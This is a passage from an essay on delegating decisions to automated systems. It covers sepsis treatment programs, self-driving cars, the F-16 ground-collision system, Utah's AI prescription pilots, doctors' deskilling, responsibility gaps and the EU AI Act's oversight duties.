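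Danaher is concerned with coercive public power, such as tax enforcement and trials, and notes that driverless cars raise other issues. His standard would be too demanding for most medical treatment, because patients regularly accept anaesthetics they do not understand. It is more relevant when a public health service adopts one sepsis program for a whole country. Citizens could understand a debate about whether the program should put survival above avoiding disability, even if few could follow how it interprets blood results. The public could therefore help to decide the default for *v*.

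### People who never agreed

The motorcyclist had no say in whether software should drive the car ahead of her. Letting each driver choose the software's settings would not help, because the driver's preferences should not determine how much danger she faces. The woman with sepsis would bear most of the consequences of her own *v*, but a driver who set his car to swerve around obstacles would put other people at risk. Rules for such cases have to be the same for everyone. In 2017 a German government commission proposed one such rule, which says that in an unavoidable crash, software must not choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.

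Pedestrians are not asked to consent to driverless cars or to human drivers. A pedestrian has little to complain about if the machine reduces her own risk, as Waymo's figures suggest its cars do. She would have a much stronger complaint if it made roads safer overall by shifting danger onto her. Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 80 people in vehicles and 20 pedestrians a year, while software would kill 30 people in vehicles and 25 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 55, but five more pedestrians would die each year. The software would have the better overall record, and most voters might prefer it if most of them travel by car.

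Public authorisation is the usual substitute for individual consent. Huq points out that Americans have no right to an individual hearing when a legislature or agency makes a general rule, even one that affects them drastically. They have to rely on elections and public consultation. In August 2023, California's utilities regulator let Waymo and Cruise carry paying passengers throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials objected, partly because driverless cars had obstructed firefighters. In October, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the state suspended the company's driverless permits.

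Authorisation of this kind gives people a public decision to argue about and an official body that can reverse it. It doesn't show that any particular pedestrian agreed, and a majority's approval would not make it fair for five more pedestrians to die each year so that others can travel more safely. A regulator can reduce that unfairness by requiring results for each group of road users as well as for the total.

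Before researchers in the United States test an emergency treatment on patients who are too ill to consent, they normally have to consult the communities those patients will come from and publicise the risks, as well as get a regulator's approval. In one trial of a blood substitute in the 2000s, people who objected could wear a bracelet so that ambulance crews would leave them out. A hospital could offer a similar way to opt out to patients who don't want a program to choose their treatment. Pedestrians can't opt out of driverless cars this way, but a community can ask a company to keep its cars away from certain places, as the Austin school district did.

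## Checks before and after the decision that can replace reviewing each one

When a nurse asks a patient before surgery whether a program may choose her treatment, the patient can agree only to the use of the program, because nobody yet knows what dose it will choose. Similarly, if the hospital's doctors will have no time to judge each decision, they have to decide beforehand what the program may do or check afterward what it did. Several established methods do this, but all of them miss things that a good reviewer with enough time would catch.

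### Tests, limits and rules made in advance

A test needs a defined task, cases with known outcomes and a pass mark set before anyone sees the results. For the sepsis program, the task might be choosing between fluid and a vasopressor for adults who have just had surgery. Testing catches mistakes that are common in the test cases but misses rare ones and any that arise only on the ward.

The pass mark is hard to choose. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, asking whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for a sepsis algorithm, and answering that nobody knows. No single figure could suit every hospital. In the earlier example, exhausted doctors chose correctly for 54% of their patients and a leading specialist for 94%, so a program that is right 80% of the time would help the exhausted doctors' patients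 and harm the specialist's.

*Operating limits* are the conditions under which a system may decide alone, such as particular streets, speeds and weather for a car. They restrict the system to conditions that its track record covers. To set them, engineers need a list of conditions and a way for the system to detect each one. Limits fail when nobody thought to list a relevant condition, or when the system can't detect that it has crossed a limit.

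The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), for example, lets a company's chatbot renew prescriptions for drugs on a fixed list. The list includes flecainide, one of the two heart-rhythm drugs that raised deaths among heart attack survivors in the trial described earlier. Doctors still prescribe flecainide to people whose hearts are otherwise healthy, but someone who was safe on it last year may have had a heart attack since. A list of drugs therefore can't be the only limit. The chatbot also has to ask about new illnesses, which works only if the patient mentions the heart attack.

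Decision rules specify what the machine should do within its limits. The rule for aborted take-offs is a good model because engineers worked out the right choice in advance, so the pilot only has to compare the plane's speed with a set threshold. Rules can also include value judgments, such as a patient's refusal of blood. They fail in situations their writers did not foresee. For example, a rule that capped fluid at three litres might protect most septic patients but kill one who was also bleeding.

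### Confidence thresholds and safety monitors

Many programs can estimate how likely they are to be right. A hospital can set a confidence threshold below which the program hands the patient over to a doctor. Suppose the program's confidence is above the threshold for 800 of 1,000 patients, and it is correct for 760 of them (95%). For the other 200, its confidence is below the threshold, and it is correct for 140 (70%). Without handover, it would be correct for 900 of the 1,000 patients.

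Handing over the 200 uncertain patients helps only if doctors get more than 140 of them right. Doctors are right about 70% of patients overall, but patients who are hard for the program are probably hard for doctors too. If doctors get 60% of these right, the total number of correct decisions falls to 880. If they have time for an extra test and get 80% right, it rises to 920. A threshold also doesn't catch mistakes made with high confidence. When the program counted a litre of fluid the nurse never gave, the chart looked normal, so nothing in it would have lowered the program's confidence.

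An independent safety monitor is a second system, usually much simpler, that blocks the first one's output if it falls outside set bounds. For example, a drug pump might refuse any dose above a maximum for the patient's weight. Suppose the program that sets doses orders a dangerous one for one patient in 1,000, and the monitor misses one dangerous dose in 20. If their failures are independent, a dangerous dose gets through once in 20,000 patients. But if both take the patient's weight from a chart on which someone typed 180 kilograms instead of 80, the monitor will pass doses it should block.

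The intensive-care doctors in Festor and colleagues' experiment did one part of the review well, stopping extreme doses, and a monitor of this kind can do that part in milliseconds. But it can't tell whether an ordinary dose of a vasopressor was the wrong choice. Other monitors are designed to judge plausible decisions as well. For example, Doctronic plans to have a language model check every conversation its chatbot holds, but two language models may well miss the same errors.

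### When nobody has time to take over

Handing over to a human works only if the human can take over in time. The driver behind the van has nine-tenths of a second, and research on takeovers suggests he needs about nine seconds to do it safely. He would also take over when the problem was at its worst, after paying little attention to the road. Under United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that steer themselves on motorways, the driver has at least ten seconds after a takeover request before the car starts slowing to a stop. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve by itself.

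Handovers can also fail because too many happen at once. In December 2025 a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a junction without working lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. So many requests arrived together that staff answered late, and some cars stood still in the road. A hospital could face the same problem if a laboratory fault made the sepsis program uncertain about every patient on the same night.

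A machine that has little time to decide therefore needs a *fallback*, a safe action it can take without human help when it is outside its limits or too uncertain to decide. A self-driving car can often stop, and an artificial pancreas that loses its sensor signal can return to the insulin rate that the user and doctor set in advance.

Even pulling over to stop can be the wrong fallback. In 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then followed its rule for side impacts and pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over would have been sensible after most minor crashes.

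Unlike a car that can stop at the kerb, the woman with sepsis is not safe while she waits for a doctor. If the program does nothing, her blood pressure keeps falling, so the hospital has to choose a default treatment in advance. It could prefer the one that is easier to reverse. A vasopressor wears off within minutes of stopping the pump, while a litre of fluid is hard to remove. The fallback might then be a low dose of vasopressor, an urgent call to a doctor and a new reading every few minutes. In the large trial of the two approaches, almost the same share of patients died on each, so a standard protocol might do little harm overall to patients whom the program cannot classify, though it would still be wrong for some of them.

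### The Air Force's ground-collision system

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or distracted, or have blacked out in a hard turn. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75% of deaths in the F-16, and the automatic system the laboratory helped develop can prevent 98% of them. The system is the pilot's fallback because the pilot may be unconscious and unable to take over.

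Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes software that predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, the software rolls the wings level at the last instant and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override the manoeuvre.

The system deliberately waits until the last instant because pilots often fly low on purpose, and one who intends to pull up will normally have done so by then. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. An unwanted pull-up could ruin an attack or endanger a nearby aircraft, and pilots who expected one might switch the system off.

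An older version only warned the pilot. A former F-16 pilot recalls in Fighter Sweep that it gave nuisance alarms and false calls to pull up. The automatic system should make fewer such mistakes because, like automatic braking in a car, it can wait longer before it acts.

During development, pilots insisted on having the final say, so the test team at first let them override the system at all times. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, extensive testing and discussions with other test pilots changed that attitude. The system in service kept an override, which suits the task because it requires a deliberate act. A conscious pilot can cancel a mistaken pull-up, but if the pilot is unconscious, the system pulls up by default. The crew is therefore safe if it does nothing, whereas at Überlingen and in the 737 MAX safety depended on what the crew did under pressure.

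The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Edwards Air Force Base describes how it saved a foreign trainee who had lost consciousness in an F-16. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system saved two pilots within four months of its introduction, and that two others died in ground collisions in the last two months of 2014, when the Air Force had only begun installing it.

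There seems to be no public count of false activations. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, testers had been adjusting the path predictions, recoveries and height margins since 2010, partly to make nuisance activations less likely. But outsiders can't compare the saves with the harm from unwanted pull-ups, or check whether pilots use the override well, unless the Air Force publishes the number of activations, how many the pilots cancelled and what happened next. The known saves are still persuasive, because an unconscious pilot in a dive has almost no other chance of surviving.

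The case supports delegating a very narrow task. The system only has to detect the last moment at which pulling up will work, which doesn't require flying better than a pilot. Its stored map limits even this ability, since the system would not detect a mast missing from the map.

### Sampled audits and investigations

In a sampled audit, doctors review a random selection of the machine's decisions after they have taken effect, using the records the machine had at the time. Ideally, the doctors decide what they would have done before they see the machine's decision, which might otherwise influence their judgment. Audits catch frequent errors and gradual declines in performance.

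Random audits are poor at catching rare errors. Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions a month, of which ten are serious mistakes. An audit of 5% has only a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten (1 − 0.95^10), and an audit of 10% has a 65% chance. All ten have reached patients by the time the audit takes place. A hospital can improve the odds by sampling more heavily where mistakes are most likely or would do the most harm.

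Investigators start from a known failure, such as a crash, a complaint or a near miss, and use the machine's logs to find the cause. A single case can expose a fault in every copy of the software, as happened with Waymo's cars around school buses. But somebody has to notice the failure first. Doctronic must tell the state about any harm from a prescription renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". If a patient on a renewed blood thinner goes to an emergency department with a bleed, the staff may not think to tell Doctronic.

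### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is running pilots that withdraw doctors' review in stages. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend some state rules for a company and monitor the results. Patients can usually wait a day for a prescription renewal and much longer for acne treatment, so if there were enough doctors, they could review every case. The pilots are therefore evidence about replacing review when there are too many decisions, but not direct evidence about the van.

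Doctronic's chatbot renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the pill bottle or label and a pharmacy database, and then asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. Complicated cases go to a doctor, and any patient or pharmacist can ask for one.

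A second company, Legion, also has permission to renew prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's system must hand over the case immediately if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. In the third pilot, Nolla Health's app goes further by issuing first prescriptions, for acne creams, after a questionnaire and a face scan. The app can choose only from treatments approved beforehand and excludes severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

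| Pilot | A doctor approves before issue | A doctor reviews every case afterwards | A doctor reviews a sample | Required agreement with doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 | 5–10% a month | No figure in the agreement |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | Afterwards | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Up to 500 | 10% a month | 95% |

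News reports disagree about whether doctors review every acne case. WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) says they must, while the headline of TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes prescribing "without direct human oversight". Utah's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires Nolla to use the oversight methods in its proposal for twelve months, and all parties must sign any change to them.

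ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages. In the first, two doctors independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second, a doctor reviews every case, but only after the app has issued the prescription. In the third, a doctor reviews a monthly sample and every case with a side effect or a handover. (ASCO AI in Oncology mentions one doctor in the first stage and gives a different timetable for the later reviews.) WBAP's claim therefore holds for the first two stages, and TechSpot's headline fits the prescriptions issued after the first stage.

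Nolla can move to the next stage only if there have been no serious adverse events, among other conditions. By the rule of three derived earlier, however, 100 reviewed cases without a serious error are still compatible with an error rate of about 3%, which would mean 300 serious errors if 10,000 people then used the app. For Doctronic, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.2% after the first 250 patients without a serious error and 0.24% after all 1,250. These bounds double if the reviewers notice only half of the serious errors. An acne cream is very unlikely to seriously harm 3% of its users, but the evidence for that comes from decades of experience with the cream rather than from the reviewed cases.

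Agreement with doctors is also an imperfect measure. If the app and the doctor agree about 95 of 100 patients, the long-run rate of agreement could be as low as 89%. A doctor who sees the app's prescription first may go along with it, and the two can make the same mistake. The seriousness of the disagreements matters more than their number, and Utah has Doctronic rate each disagreement for risk.

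### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, arguing that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment. The board's chairman, family doctor Alan Smith, says he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Smith sums up the response they got as "no, you don't have a say in it". None of the five AI specialists who oversee the pilot is a doctor.

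The state refused the next day. In its reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce points out that a doctor still reviewed every renewal, that medical specialists had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role is only advisory. The doctor's review is a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, but it doesn't answer the board's main worry, about renewals without a doctor's approval. The campaign group Public Citizen similarly complained in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

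Doctronic has a reasonable reply to the demand for a fresh assessment. The company claims in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, a chatbot that asks about side effects every time might be more careful than current practice. But Doctronic has an interest in saying this, and a fair test would compare patients' health under the chatbot with their health under ordinary renewals, which agreement rates don't measure.

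The pilot has moved slowly. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, no disagreement rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk" and no robust evidence yet of benefits. In July the company expected to fully automate renewals soon, but Tanner reports that in November a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request.

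Utah has since drafted a law that separates real review from its substitutes. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that "meaningful review" would require a licensed professional to judge the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect. Checking a sample, checking afterwards or only confirming that the system ran would not count. Nor would a chance to stop the machine before it goes ahead, which rules out level 6 on Sheridan's scale. The draft also excludes review by someone with too many cases, too little time or too little information.

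The draft allows systems to act without meaningful review only under a temporary agreement with regular audits. This seems the right way to treat substitutes for review, because it lets a hospital use sampling without pretending that a doctor has looked at each patient. The sepsis program would need such an agreement even if a doctor were at the bedside, unless she had enough time and information to judge its choice.

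### Taking the authority away again

Delegation is safer if people can reverse it, and they are more likely to reverse it if they have agreed beforehand on when they would. Either Utah or Doctronic can end their agreement at any time and for any reason, but this right doesn't oblige either of them to act. Officials who have promoted a pilot may explain away its first bad results.

A numerical trigger would be harder to explain away. Suppose regulators would accept one serious error in 1,000 renewals, and decide in advance to pause the program if it makes four serious errors in its first 1,250 renewals. This rule would pause a program with the acceptable error rate about 4% of the time, and one with five times that rate about 87% of the time. Regulators could make the rule stricter, but that would cause more needless pauses. They would also want to be able to pause the program earlier, since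 one bizarre mistake can reveal a fault that would take months to show up in the error count.

A system's authority to decide should also lapse when the system changes. Waymo's school-bus fault came with a software release, so permission for the previous version did not guarantee that the new one was safe. Utah's draft law would make hospitals record which version of each tool they run, which patients they use it on and who is told when it fails. Without those records, a hospital could not be sure which patients it had used a faulty version on.

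A hospital could withdraw only part of a program's authority, by stopping it from treating patients with kidney failure or by requiring a doctor's approval again for a month. A company that withdraws a car's authority to drive itself in traffic still needs a fallback for the journey under way.

### Whether people can take the task back

Stopping the machine is difficult partly because people then have to do its work. If a chatbot handles 10,000 renewals a month and a doctor needs five minutes for each, taking over the work would require about 830 hours a month, or five full-time doctors, and the state may no longer have five to spare.

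The doctors may also have lost some of the skill. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The study compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

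The result is worrying because the doctors were very experienced, but the study did not assign patients at random, and other things changed. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. When they used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, slightly below their earlier unaided rate. AI usually raises detection, which suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors were hurrying, though chance could explain this smaller gap. Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the AI's markings, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

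Evidence from aviation suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation reduced. The pilots could still handle the controls well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising a failed instrument. If medicine is similar, the doctor will still be able to insert a line and set a pump, but may be slower to work out which drug the patient needs.

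Whether AI will have this effect on doctors in general is unsettled. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Eric Poon of Duke Health, who was still asking this in November 2026 but observed that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable".

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the source of the point about operators who get less practice, suggests that the problem will grow. The first people to supervise an automated plant learned the job by doing it, so they have skills that their successors will never acquire. Bainbridge also noted that people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it, and that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because their operators rarely have to step in. Doctors who train with the AI from the start may never learn to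 find adenomas unaided, as the Polish doctors had.

The opposing view is that some old skills stop being useful. In Tanner's article, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, recalls worrying about how younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would deal with complications, since they didn't know how to open the abdomen. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to open it, because the newer techniques can handle many of those complications.

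Chehade's example is good, but it depends on the new methods being enough when something goes wrong. They aren't always, and surgeons still convert a small share of keyhole operations to open ones. Similarly, the US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars once satellites made it seem obsolete, then brought it back in 2015 because an enemy might disable the satellites.

Which skills to keep therefore depends on the fallback. Passengers in a car that can always stop by itself don't need to know how to drive. A hospital that relies on doctors to take over from the sepsis program has to keep them in practice. If the fallback is instead a written protocol that a nurse can follow, the hospital could maintain less of that skill, but it would still need a few people who know enough about sepsis to rewrite the protocol when it is wrong.

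## Who answers for harm and what the law requires

If a hospital keeps using a faulty sepsis protocol and a patient dies, her family can ask who should have corrected it. The answer is less obvious when a program chose the treatment by itself and nobody knew it was about to make a mistake. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) sets out two conditions that philosophers usually require before holding someone responsible for a harm. The person must have controlled the actions that caused it (the control condition) and been in a position to know what they were doing (the knowledge condition).

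Delegation makes both conditions, control and knowledge, harder to meet. The driver behind the van has no time to brake and does not know what the car will do until it acts. The engineers know a great deal about how the software generally brakes, but they knew nothing about this van and were not controlling the car. The doctor who lets the sepsis program start a vasopressor has some control because she can stop the pump, but she cannot tell whether starting the drug was one of the program's mistakes.

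Some of these people do know about the risk. A hospital deciding whether to install a program that is right about 90 patients in 100 knows that the program will choose wrongly for about ten. The hospital cannot foresee or control each mistake, but it can find out how often mistakes happen and act on what it finds. Much of the dispute about responsibility is over whether that is enough to make the hospital responsible.

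### The responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which nobody seems to have had enough knowledge and control to be blamed. Andreas Matthias raised the problem in a 2004 paper on machines that learn. As Danaher (2022) recounts in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, people normally hold a machine's designers, owners or operators responsible for its failures because they control how it works. Matthias argued that this stops making sense when a machine learns from experience to do things that nobody programmed, so society must either accept that nobody is responsible for some of what these machines do or give up the benefits of using them.

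Danaher cites a European Commission report that distinguishes between having nobody to explain such a harm publicly, nobody to blame for it and nobody to pay compensation. The report also identifies gaps in responsibility that exist before any harm occurs, such as nobody having a duty to make the machine safe. One gap can exist without the others. For example, an insurer can pay the family of a woman who died after taking the wrong drug even if nobody deserves blame, and blaming a doctor does not oblige anyone to repair the software.

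Most attempts to close the gap trace responsibility back to people who made earlier decisions. The philosopher Sven Nyholm compares machines to subordinates, whose supervisors can be responsible for what they do without controlling every movement. Others compare machines to trained animals. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, develops the tracing approach furthest. She traces responsibility to everyone who took part in the decision to delegate, including the person who used the system and those who designed, constrained and approved it. In her view, they remain responsible even though they lacked control and knowledge when the harm happened.

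On Porter's account, people can be responsible in this sense without being to blame. Those who delegated are to blame if they were negligent, ignored moral values when they assessed the risk, or delegated for a purpose that did not justify the danger. A hospital that carefully tested a sepsis program and adopted it because it saved lives would have to answer for a death the program caused, but might not deserve blame for it.

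Danaher describes Daniel Tigard's objection that there was never a gap to close. If some person is a fitting target for blame, there is no gap, and if nobody is, the demand for a culprit is mistaken. This is a good reply to people who think that every death must be somebody's fault, since competent surgeons sometimes lose patients without anyone being at fault. But it doesn't help a family that needs money, or protect the next patient if nobody has a duty to find out what went wrong.

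It is easier to accept that nobody can be blamed for a harm than that nobody had the job of preventing it. A reasonable test for any legal arrangement is whether it places responsibility on someone who could have prevented the harm.

### When nobody should have to choose

Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and whatever a person does leaves a moral stain. For example, a doctor may have time to save an 80-year-old patient or a 50-year-old one, but not both. She can persuade herself that the choice wasn't tragic, make it and live with the consequences, or pass it to someone else. Each of these has drawbacks, and passing it on normally shifts the burden to another person. Danaher argues that a machine can sometimes take over the choice with less psychological and moral harm, but only if people accept that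 nobody is responsible for it in the usual way.

He acknowledges that some gaps are still bad and that some machines could make tragic choices harder. The argument also does not cover ordinary mistakes. If a program gives the woman with sepsis a vasopressor because it miscounted her fluid, no obligations conflicted, and her family has good reason to want someone to answer for the error.

Even in the tragic cases, someone has to decide what the machine should prioritise. A committee that tells a program to favour younger patients has made the choice in advance for people it will never meet. That may well be easier to bear than choosing between two patients in the next room, so Danaher's argument is a good reason to spare the doctor at the bedside but a weaker reason to excuse the committee, which had months to think and can change the rule.

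### Operators with no reasonable alternative

A person may keep the formal power to decide and still have no sensible option except following the machine. In 1998 the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven called this *epistemic enslavement*. As Rooksby (2009) explains in *How to be a responsible slave*, an enslaved user depends on a computer for claims that she cannot check herself. She also works in conditions that stop her from questioning it:

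- Nobody can follow everything the computers are doing.
- She has to decide very quickly, without outside help.
- The system may contain errors that testing did not find.
- She therefore cannot examine its reliability as she might examine a human expert's.

Van den Hoven concludes that such a user cannot think for herself about what to do or fully justify it to others, so she is not morally responsible for a disaster caused by the system's error.

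Rooksby replies that this kind of dependence is very common. People rely on mechanics and on the engineers who designed their offices, and remain responsible agents. She also denies that the user has to believe the computer. An air traffic controller might see a plane heading for a runway that the system reports as clear. The controller may believe her eyes but still act on the report, because the system is usually more reliable than she is. If this leads to a crash, she can argue that deferring was rational without claiming that the computer compelled her. Under Millar and Kerr's argument, doctors who follow a program with a better record can make the same defence.

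Users may also be free to choose how to act on a claim they cannot check. In a French case that van den Hoven discusses, police officers shot and killed a driver after a computer wrongly reported that his car was stolen. Rooksby points out that even if the officers had to accept the report, it contained no instruction to shoot. Similarly, a doctor who accepts that her patient needs a vasopressor can still start with a low dose and watch the response. The driver behind the van does not have this freedom, and Rooksby accepts that some operators in his position are not responsible.

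The two philosophers also disagree about what people owe before an emergency. Van den Hoven gives each user a duty to make sure the job can be done without causing harm, so someone who works with an unsafe system cannot fully excuse herself by saying she had to trust it. Rooksby objects that this asks too much of employees, because even specialists cannot find every bug, and a junior employee would have to check whether her superiors had entered false information. She assigns the duty first to the organisation, which can then divide it fairly and give staff time, training and safe ways to report problems.

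Rooksby's position is more convincing when only the organisation can fix the problem. A nurse may notice that the sepsis program counts fluid as given as soon as a doctor orders it. She can reasonably be expected to report this, but only the hospital can suspend the program or make the company correct it.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex system fails, blame can fall on the human operator nearest to it, even if that person had little control. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

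The Uber crash of 2018 is a partial example. A self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Investigators found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her correctly. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking and programmed its own software to wait a second before braking hard. It had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

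Vasquez had some control, because she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe if she had been watching the road instead of her phone. Blaming her was therefore not simply a mistake. But people are known to be bad at watching a machine that rarely needs intervention, and Uber could have prepared for that by keeping the second operator or leaving the car's factory-installed automatic braking on. Punishing the man behind the van for failing to supervise his car would be a much clearer case of misplaced blame, because he had only nine-tenths of a second to react.

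### How malpractice law could push doctors out

A doctor with an hour to decide can also become a target for blame, and the fear of it may change how she treats patients. Ian Kerr, who helped to write the best-known argument for delegating to expert machines, later helped to write a warning about where it could lead. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, predict the following steps under American law:

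1. A machine becomes demonstrably better than doctors at diagnosis in some specialty.
2. Malpractice law makes its use the *standard of care*, the level of treatment that patients are legally entitled to. A hospital that relies on doctors instead risks a lawsuit whenever something goes wrong.
3. A doctor who overrules the machine takes a large legal risk, so doctors defer to it. Demand for them falls, and fewer people train in the specialty.
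4. Medical databases fill up with the machine's own diagnoses and the results of treatments based on them. Later systems learn from these records, and doctors find it harder to notice when the machine is performing badly.

The last step becomes more serious if machines also choose treatments. Suppose that for septic patients with a certain pattern of blood results, 80% would survive on more fluid and 70% on a vasopressor, but the program always recommends the vasopressor. If doctors sometimes overrule it, the records of 1,000 such patients might include 200 who received fluid, of whom 160 survived, and 800 who received the vasopressor, of whom 560 survived. The difference in survival would give researchers a reason to investigate. Once the program decides every treatment, the records would show 700 survivors out of 1,000 on the vasopressor, with no patients on fluid for comparison.

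Froomkin and colleagues would change malpractice law so that the standard of care requires a human doctor to participate meaningfully. They acknowledge that this would be expensive, because hospitals would pay for both the machine and the doctors. They also recognise a conflict between society's interest in keeping human judgment involved and the patient's interest in the best outcome. If doctors tend to make a better machine's results worse, as the experiments on overrides suggest, some patients would receive worse treatment now so that later patients could benefit from better data.

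A hospital may be able to get the data more cheaply by randomly assigning a small share of consenting patients to another treatment that doctors consider reasonable. Random assignment would also avoid the bias in comparisons that depend on doctors' own choices. It would not preserve doctors' skills, though, so it would solve only half of the problem Froomkin and colleagues describe.

### When a doctor may, must or must not rely on the program

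Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, rejects the second step of that argument, at least for English law. In England a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did, a rule from the 1957 case *Bolam*. A later case, *Bolitho*, added that the opinion must have a logical basis. Berz argues that a better average record does not by itself make a program part of responsible practice. Her conditions are roughly these:

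| The doctor | Conditions |
|---|---|
| may use the program | Regulators have approved it, it suits this patient, and the patient knows if it plays a meaningful part in the treatment |
| must use it or justify not doing so | A body such as NICE, which assesses treatments for the English health service, has also endorsed it, and doctors know its purpose, data and limits |
| must justify rejecting its advice | It is also working within its intended scope, and she can understand in medical terms why it gave this advice |
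| must not simply rely on it | It is unapproved or outside its scope, or other evidence contradicts it and she has not checked |

The doctor needs more than unease to justify departing from the program's recommendation. She could point out that the program was not designed for patients like this one, or that the patient refused. The old letter about a drug reaction would presumably be a good reason too.

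Berz argues, in part, that a program can outperform the average doctor without outperforming a particular doctor. That argument would protect a leading specialist, but it is a poor defence for an exhausted doctor at the end of a night shift. It is especially weak because, as Berz explains, negligence law holds doctors to a common standard so that courts don't have to measure each one's ability.

Berz's requirement that the doctor understand the advice is also hard to reconcile with the evidence that explanations seldom help doctors catch a program's mistakes. She could answer that the requirement lets doctors account for their decisions, whether or not it makes those decisions more accurate. But she also suggests that when a patient's life is at stake and the program gives no clear reason, the doctor may have a duty to investigate further. Investigating takes time, and for the woman with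 sepsis the delay could do more harm than the mistake it was meant to prevent.

The framework assumes that a doctor makes the final decision. If the program starts the drug by itself, a court may have no doctor's decision to judge. The important questions are then whether the hospital should have adopted the program, limited it differently or noticed its errors sooner, which are decisions people had time to make.

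Berz's proposals about evidence would work well there. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet*, the court looked more favourably on a worker's evidence about noise because the employer had failed to take the measurements it was obliged to take. Berz would extend this to hospitals that fail to record what a program recommended and how staff responded. Courts usually need to find first that there was a duty to keep the record. The EU's AI Act will create such a duty by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months.

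### Europe's duty to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Bauer summarises it, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority.

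None of this applies yet, because the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. National Law Review lists medical devices among those products, so the later date would normally apply to the sepsis program. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change and took effect on 27 July, attributes it to delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements.

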